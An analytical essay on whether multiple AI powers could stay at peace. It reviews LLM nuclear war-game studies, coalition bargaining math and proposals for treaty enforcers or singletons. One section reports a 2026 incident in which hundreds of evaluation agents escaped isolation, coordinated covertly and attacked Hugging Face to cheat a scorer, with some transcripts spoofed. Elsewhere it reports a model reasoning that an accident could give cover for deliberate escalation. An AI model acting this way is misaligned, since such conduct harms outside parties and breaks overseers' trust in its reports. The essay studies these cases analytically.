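Much of the concern about models and war comes from crisis simulations. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented nations facing situations such as invasions and cyber attacks (described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar results.

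Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated longer crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower, and the 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides publicly announced what they intended to do and secretly chose their actual move. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, but a random accident in the simulation raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

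Deadlines had a striking effect on GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back while they escalated. In games with a deadline it won six out of eight, and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game Claude was close to total victory with a turn to spare and took GPT-5.2's caution as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. (Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest of the story.)

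The accidents also tested how models handle private information, because only the side that had an accident knew it was one. Claude sometimes reasoned that its rival's ignorance would give it cover to escalate deliberately. Countries using a channel for reporting incidents, like the one the United States and China have announced, would face the same temptation.

Similarity didn't guarantee peace either. When two copies of Claude played each other, both had a record of doing what they said, but the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Each model played itself only once, so we can conclude little more than that a credible rival can be either reassuring or frightening.

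Payne's simulation may have left little room for a peaceful settlement. Every game produced a winner, and he describes the victory conditions as game-theoretic and the scenarios as deliberately artificial. Two players who care only about winning are like the fully spiteful rivals described earlier, who had no bargaining range. The models' refusal to concede might be a sensible response to the game rather than evidence that they can't compromise.

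The same caution applies to preventive war. In every game about a shift in power, models argued for acting before the balance changed, which fits the theory. But at least one of those scenarios included a warning to the rising side that its opportunity might not come again, so the models were partly repeating a reason for war that they had been given.

### How often would the same models choose nuclear weapons?

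In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for single decisions instead of having them play a whole game. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy and varied which country the model was advising and how the question was framed. Eight models answered each version five times, giving 380,560 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nuclear use alone was much rarer. Gemini chose it most often, in 1.9 percent of responses, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

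This looks very different from Payne's 95 percent, but his games gave the models many more chances, averaging about 31 choices per game across both sides. If each choice had an independent 1.9 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 45 percent of such games would include it. The remaining difference could come from the deadlines, the pressure from an opponent or the particular models he used.

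The answers also depended on details. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike made three of them choose nuclear options more often. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

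Answers often changed when the same question was repeated, and all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Each run shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows random variation, so a different set-up might produce more consistent answers.

This inconsistency would make it harder for an AI power to prove its intentions by letting a rival examine a copy of it. The rival would learn little about what the original would do from testing the copy once. It could run the copy many times to estimate the odds, but it would have to reproduce the wording, language and circumstances of a real crisis, which it can't know in advance.

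### How much carries over

The same general kind of system agrees too readily in a sale and makes no concessions in a nuclear crisis, so neither result shows a model's natural attitude to compromise. Framing also affects models newer than Payne's, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland, those two and the six other models tested all escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion.

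Nothing was at stake for any of these models. Quek could argue that small stakes led him to underestimate the effect in people, but it is unclear in which direction the absence of stakes would shift a model's behavior. Payne suggests that his models may lack the fear that has restrained human leaders, or may have learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. A model playing a part in a story may escalate because escalation is what happens in such stories.

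Comparing models with people helps, but few of these studies do it. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 war game between the United States and China in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. That gap may have changed since. Tewolde and colleagues note that earlier models were especially forgiving compared with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas the recent models they tested cheated consistently when they played only once. The games differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a reason not to assume that new models will behave like earlier ones.

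The results apply best to governments that use language models as advisers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model can still influence the options that leaders see. An official would also describe the crisis to the model in words, and the wording could change the advice. The theory of peace among autonomous AI powers instead concerns agents that have clear goals, estimate their odds sensibly and can commit themselves to a deal. Today's models often fall short on the first two, and in CoopEval they could make binding deals only because the experiment enforced them.

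### The July 2026 agent incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, mentioned earlier, is one large case from outside these games. OpenAI's agents were taking an evaluation called ExploitGym at the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices over six days and published its report on 26 August.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, their motive, as METR reconstructed it, was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

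*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents developed a universal way to cheat. They then worked together for days on ways to make the scorer accept their cheats.

This is good evidence that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale without permission. Hundreds of them found a common purpose within days, and this harmed an outside company. It weakens Barnett's suggestion that AIs might be as disunited as the richest people are, at least for agents from the same developer working on the same task.

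The July incident is much weaker evidence about whether rivals can make peace. The agents all wanted to beat the same scorer, and one agent could share a cheat with another without losing it. They had no prize to divide, whereas two AI powers that wanted the same computing capacity would have to decide who got how much. The agents also weren't threatening each other with war.

According to noze, METR found that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. If an AI power offered its agents' records as proof that it was keeping a treaty, its rival would have good reason to ask for evidence that the agents hadn't altered them.

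## Does peace among many powers need a single authority after all?

Nearly all the calculations so far have involved two sides. In a world with three AI powers, or fifty, some of them may do better by joining forces against the rest, even if each would lose by fighting alone. (Worked figures in this section without a named source are illustrative.)

### Three equal powers

Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and share a prize worth 1. Any two of them are certain to defeat the third. A war destroys a share c of the prize, so the winners have 1 − c to divide. Assume allies can commit to a split before the war.

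Let the three powers hold shares x, y and z. A pair has nothing to gain from attacking the third power if the two of them already hold at least 1 − c. A division is therefore safe only if

x + y ≥ 1 − c, x + z ≥ 1 − c, and y + z ≥ 1 − c.

Adding these up counts each share twice, and the shares total 1, so

2 ≥ 3(1 − c), which means c ≥ 1/3.

Equal shares are safe if war destroys at least a third of the prize, but no division is safe if it destroys less. Between two powers, by contrast, any loss from war creates a bargaining range.

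Suppose three powers hold equal shares of a prize, and war would destroy a tenth of it. A and B could attack C and take 0.45 each. To prevent this, C might offer B a new division that gives B 0.50, C 0.30 and A 0.20. But A and C would then hold only 0.50 between them, and they could get 0.90 by attacking B. No later offer solves the problem, because the two poorest powers never hold more than two-thirds of the prize between them, so they can always gain by attacking the third.

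Peace is somewhat harder to secure among more powers. If any majority of equal powers can defeat the rest, no division of the prize among five powers is safe unless war would destroy at least 40 percent of it. Among fifty powers, the threshold rises to 48 percent.

An unsafe division need not lead to war, since a power facing certain defeat might give up its share without a fight. But Gallop (2017), in *More dangerous than dyads*, found that war can be an equilibrium when three players bargain, even without private information or a commitment problem. He argues that the standard model guarantees an agreement everyone prefers to war only because it has exactly two bargainers.

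A third power can also spread a war that began for ordinary reasons. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* models a state with an enemy on each side. Private information about one enemy can lead to war with both, because the result of one war changes the balance of power in the other dispute. The second enemy may join in while the central state is busy, as in the article's example of the Napoleonic Wars. Or the central state may attack one enemy early to strengthen itself against the other, as in the article's example of the First World War.

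### When allies can't trust each other

The three-power example assumed that allies keep their word. Suppose instead that they can't commit to doing so, that the powers have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and that any group with more than half of the remaining strength can eliminate the others. If the two strongest powers eliminate the weakest, the strongest can then eliminate its ally. The second-strongest foresees this and refuses to join the attack. The weakest refuses to ally with either of the others for the same reason. No alliance forms, so all three survive.

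In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) showed that groups of three or more can hold together in this way under majority rule, but groups of two generally can't. They infer that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. The reasoning assumes that two members who ally against the third are unequal in power. If they were exactly equal, neither could eliminate the other afterwards, so they could safely attack the third.

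Binding promises make peace easier between two powers, but they can make it harder among three, because two powers can then trust each other enough to attack the third. All three could prevent this by making a binding promise never to join such an attack, but they would have to do so before any two made their own pact. AI powers that learn to make binding promises may therefore end up racing to form alliances.

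### Are two great powers safer than many?

Political scientists had a similar debate during the Cold War. In 1964 Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers was more stable than one with several. With two, each power knows who its main opponent is, watches it closely and relies on its own weapons rather than on allies who may desert it. Among several powers, each may leave the others to deal with an aggressor, as they did with Germany in the 1930s. An ally can also drag its partners into a war, as in 1914.

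Deutsch and Singer published the opposite view the same year in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. They called a system stable if it was likely to avoid large-scale war, keep any one nation from becoming dominant and preserve most of its members. With more powers, each has more possible partners and less attention to give any one rival. A power that divides its attention equally among the others gives a rival all of it in a world of two powers but only a fifth in a world of six. Deutsch and Singer thought a quarrel was unlikely to escalate unless it took up a large enough share of a government's attention.

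That argument may not apply to autonomous AI systems, since a system could run more copies of itself to watch more rivals. Chips and electricity would still limit the number of copies, but that limit might be far looser than the one working hours place on a foreign ministry.

Later statistical studies, which separate the number of predominant states from the way alliances divide them, support parts of both arguments. Having only two predominant states seems to reduce the risk of the most serious wars, but having all the major powers line up in two opposing blocs seems dangerous. The record can't settle the question, because the Cold War is the only clear case of two predominant powers in modern times, and both had nuclear weapons. It still gives some reason to consider the alliances among AI powers as well as their number.

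### Unification by treaty

Powers that fear one another's alliances could create an enforcer strong enough to protect every member from the others. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses this under the heading "unification by treaty". He argues that a world that starts with many AI powers could become a singleton by agreement, perhaps almost immediately.

The powers would have a lot to gain. They could avoid wars and arms races, take time to test new forms of AI, and settle space at a sensible pace.

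Bostrom sees three main obstacles, the first of which is checking that everyone complies. Inspectors might steal secrets, and digital minds could design weapons without leaving much physical trace. Reliable lie detection would help, but a leader could order subordinates to cheat in secret and then have her own memory of the order erased. To prevent this, states could agree to test their officials regularly, but that would work only if the tests began before anyone had a chance to prepare a way around them.

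Another obstacle is punishing cheats, since a party might gain so much by cheating that it no longer cared whether the others left the treaty. Bostrom's solution is an independent agency with enough force to overcome one or several of the signatories. The parties could jointly oversee its design, much as two AI systems might build a successor together. He says the agency would in effect have to be a singleton to enforce treaties about the vital security of rival states.

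The powers also have to divide the gains, which exposes them to the clashing demands and commitment races described earlier. Bostrom thinks such tactics would affect the terms of an agreement, but he sees no clear reason why they would delay it for long if the powers were going to agree at all.

If the powers don't agree, they may fight. Bostrom expects that either one faction would then win and form a singleton, or the conflict would never end. He gives little attention to the possibility that the powers stay armed and deter one another without a comprehensive agreement. In the three-power example, if war would destroy half the prize, equal shares are safe without an enforcer.

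He does give a reason to doubt that deterrence would work on digital minds. An aggressor that could restore its population from backups would have little fear of a defender able to kill nine-tenths of that population. The aggressor might also tolerate the loss of its factories and power stations if it expected to live indefinitely. A defender would then need to threaten the backups or something else the aggressor couldn't replace.

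In his earlier essay on singletons, Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Governments may therefore be most willing to accept a strong enforcer after the kind of war it would be meant to prevent.

### AI systems that merge

Wei Dai, who disputed Barnett's account of war between humans and AIs, has long argued that AI systems might merge into one. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. Trading requires them to negotiate, enforce contracts and accept that they don't know everything about each other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers and employees to serve the owners' interests. Two AI systems might find merging much more attractive, because they could create a third system that works for the combined goals of both.

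Two systems, A and B, could combine their goals by adding up the scores that each gives to an outcome. Suppose A's score has a weight of 0.7 and B's has a weight of 0.3. If each system's score is its share of resources, the merged system gives everything to A, because a unit of resources adds 0.7 to the total if A gets it and 0.3 if B does. If each score is the logarithm of the share, so that each additional unit adds less than the one before, A gets 70 percent and B gets 30. The two systems would have to bargain over how to calculate the scores as well as how to weight them, so a merger wouldn't remove the problem of dividing the gains.

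Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, adds that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't. If merging brings a large advantage, developers could put their AIs at a disadvantage by keeping control of them.

No existing AI system can merge with another in this sense, and the ability would probably develop gradually. Systems of similar design might manage it first and form blocs, and the three-power example suggests these blocs could endanger everyone outside them. If the ability became easy to use and widespread, the result might be a peaceful singleton. That would support the hope that AI systems can avoid war, but it would leave one power instead of many.

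### A body that enforces only peace

A treaty could create a weaker body that only enforces non-aggression. Its members would keep their own laws, taxes and goals, and could compete in any way short of force. On this view, a multipolar world needs an authority only over war.

Existing proposals show how limited such a body might be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI but preserve access to current, safe applications. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs. It would have no general power to govern. But the treaty would also restrict research, and the penalties Scher considers for violators range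 from sanctions to destroying infrastructure.

A body with a narrow purpose could still count as a singleton. Bostrom allows for one that does little more than guarantee security and that people hardly notice in daily life. But his definition also requires control over such things as taxation and territory. A body that stopped members from conquering each other would have some control over territory, since it would keep borders where they were, but it might not control taxation.

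A narrow remit may also be hard to keep narrow. In the preventive-war example, the declining side attacks because it expects the rising side to be stronger soon, even if the rising side has committed no aggression. To remove that motive, the enforcer would have to slow the shift in power or guarantee the declining side's share afterwards. If the shift came from AI, the enforcer might have to decide who could build which models. Members might then prefer to give up their remaining weapons for good rather than leave the balance open to challenge.

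### A test for the enforcer

Whether such a body ends a multipolar world depends on what it is allowed to decide and whether its members can leave or replace it. The table compares two existing unions and three possible arrangements on both points.

| Arrangement | What it may decide | Can members leave or replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Trade and many other laws, but it has no army of its own | A member can leave, normally within two years of giving notice |
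| United States | Federal law, taxes and war | No state can leave by its own decision |
| Non-aggression body | Whether a member has used force, and how to respond | Depends on the treaty |
| Joint project with a monopoly on AGI | Who may build AGI, and perhaps how they may use it | A member that left to build its own would break the monopoly |
| Merged successor | Everything its makers handed over to it | Not once its makers have given up their power |

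A merged successor with unlimited control is a singleton. A non-aggression body that members can replace leaves many powers in existence, even if no single member can defy it. The question hardly arises for firms while governments can control them, because they are already under an authority that can stop them from fighting.

The monopoly on AGI is the hardest to classify. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* proposes a monopoly modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project should also prevent the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Unlike Intelsat's decisions, which affected one industry, control of AGI could affect every industry and army.

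Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the possibility that the first AGI project turns into a world government. It tentatively prefers a government-led project to a private one, because corporate boards were not designed to hold political power. A company's AI might obey the chief executive by default, which could make that person a de facto dictator.

The right to leave creates a problem of its own. If a rising power can leave as soon as it becomes strong, the treaty is no better than an ordinary promise. A long notice period would help. In the preventive-war example, the declining side's chance of winning was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and war now was worth 4 to it. Suppose an enforcer guarantees it 0.45 of the prize each year, but the rising side gives notice at once and is free after T years. Peace is then worth

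4.5 − 3.5 × 0.9^T

to the declining side. This is more than 4 only if the notice period is at least 19 years. If the declining side received the whole prize during the notice period, four years would be enough. A power that expected AI to transform the world within a decade might think a 19-year notice period was much the same as permanent membership.

The members could instead give up the right to leave but keep the right to replace the enforcer by a vote. A simple majority would be too low a threshold, because in the three-power example two powers could vote to switch the enforcer off and then attack the third. With ten equal powers and a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize, replacement should take at least nine votes. Eight powers hold 0.8 of the prize and could gain by fighting for the 0.9 left after a war, but nine already hold 0.9. But any two members could then keep a bad enforcer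 in place.

Voting rules also mean little if the enforcer can ignore them. If the enforcer is an AI system stronger than all the members together, they have to trust it to let them replace it. They could keep more control by jointly holding its weapons or computing power, but then it might be too weak to stop a determined coalition.

Creating an enforcer could also provoke a war. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that even the prospect of a takeover by a single AGI is dangerous, because rivals might strike first to prevent it. A power that suspected the others of designing the joint enforcer to favour themselves would have a similar motive to strike before the handover. It would have less to fear from an enforcer with a narrow remit.

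The case for peace without a singleton therefore needs a narrow definition of "singleton". If the word covers any body strong enough to forbid war, some multipolar worlds may need one to stay at peace, particularly where war would do little damage to the winners. But that need wouldn't justify a single authority over everything else.

### Who pays for the peace?

Powers can settle their disputes in ways that harm others. Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1768, and its victories alarmed Austria so much that Austria and Russia seemed likely to fight. Frederick the Great of Prussia favoured a settlement in which Russia, Austria and Prussia would all take land from Poland. They did so in 1772, and Poland lost almost a third of its territory. The Polish parliament ratified the loss the following year under pressure from the three powers. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and all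 three divided what was left in 1795. Poland didn't regain its independence until 1918.

The first partition helped keep the peace between Austria and Russia. It was also compatible with Deutsch and Singer's definition of stability, since most states survived and none became dominant. European governments similarly divided much of Africa by treaty in the late nineteenth century without going to war with one another over it. Africans were not represented at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, where those governments agreed on rules for claiming territory.

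Two powers can reach a bargain more easily if they can take from a weak third party. In the earlier clash between two AI powers, each had bound itself to demand 60 percent of a prize, so war followed. If they could take an amount worth another 20 percent of the prize from a third party unable to resist, both could have their 60 percent. The terms of a settlement depend on power even between two sides, and a party with no power may not get to negotiate at all.

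One reply is that the strong need property rights too. If AI powers use the same law among themselves as with everyone else, a power that seized a weak neighbour's property would make its own property less secure. Hanson's hope for people in a world run by AIs rests on this idea, which is also part of the argument for giving AI systems economic rights.

The reply works only if the law is the same. Eighteenth-century monarchs respected many of one another's claims while taking Polish land, and AI powers could likewise write rules that protected only members' data centres. As noted earlier, powers that merged might not need such a law.

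Wide membership is another protection. Since 1945 the United Nations has admitted small states as well as large ones, and its charter forbids conquest. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council authorised the use of force, and a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out. But Iraq wasn't a great power. Any of the council's five permanent members could have vetoed action against itself.

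Weak members can also gain influence if stronger ones need them, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people might find coalition partners among the AIs. This depends on the balance among the strong. If two powers each have a strength of 4, a third party with a strength of 1 decides who wins. If there are three powers with strengths of 5, 4 and 3, the weak party never decides the outcome, because any two of them can beat the third even if the weak party joins it.

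A joint enforcer could protect people permanently if they took part in designing it. Bostrom mentions that a treaty might guarantee everyone a standard of living and protect digital minds from abuse. But he expects the enforcer to serve "all the parties that have a say in its construction". If AI powers negotiate the treaty among themselves, most people may have no say.
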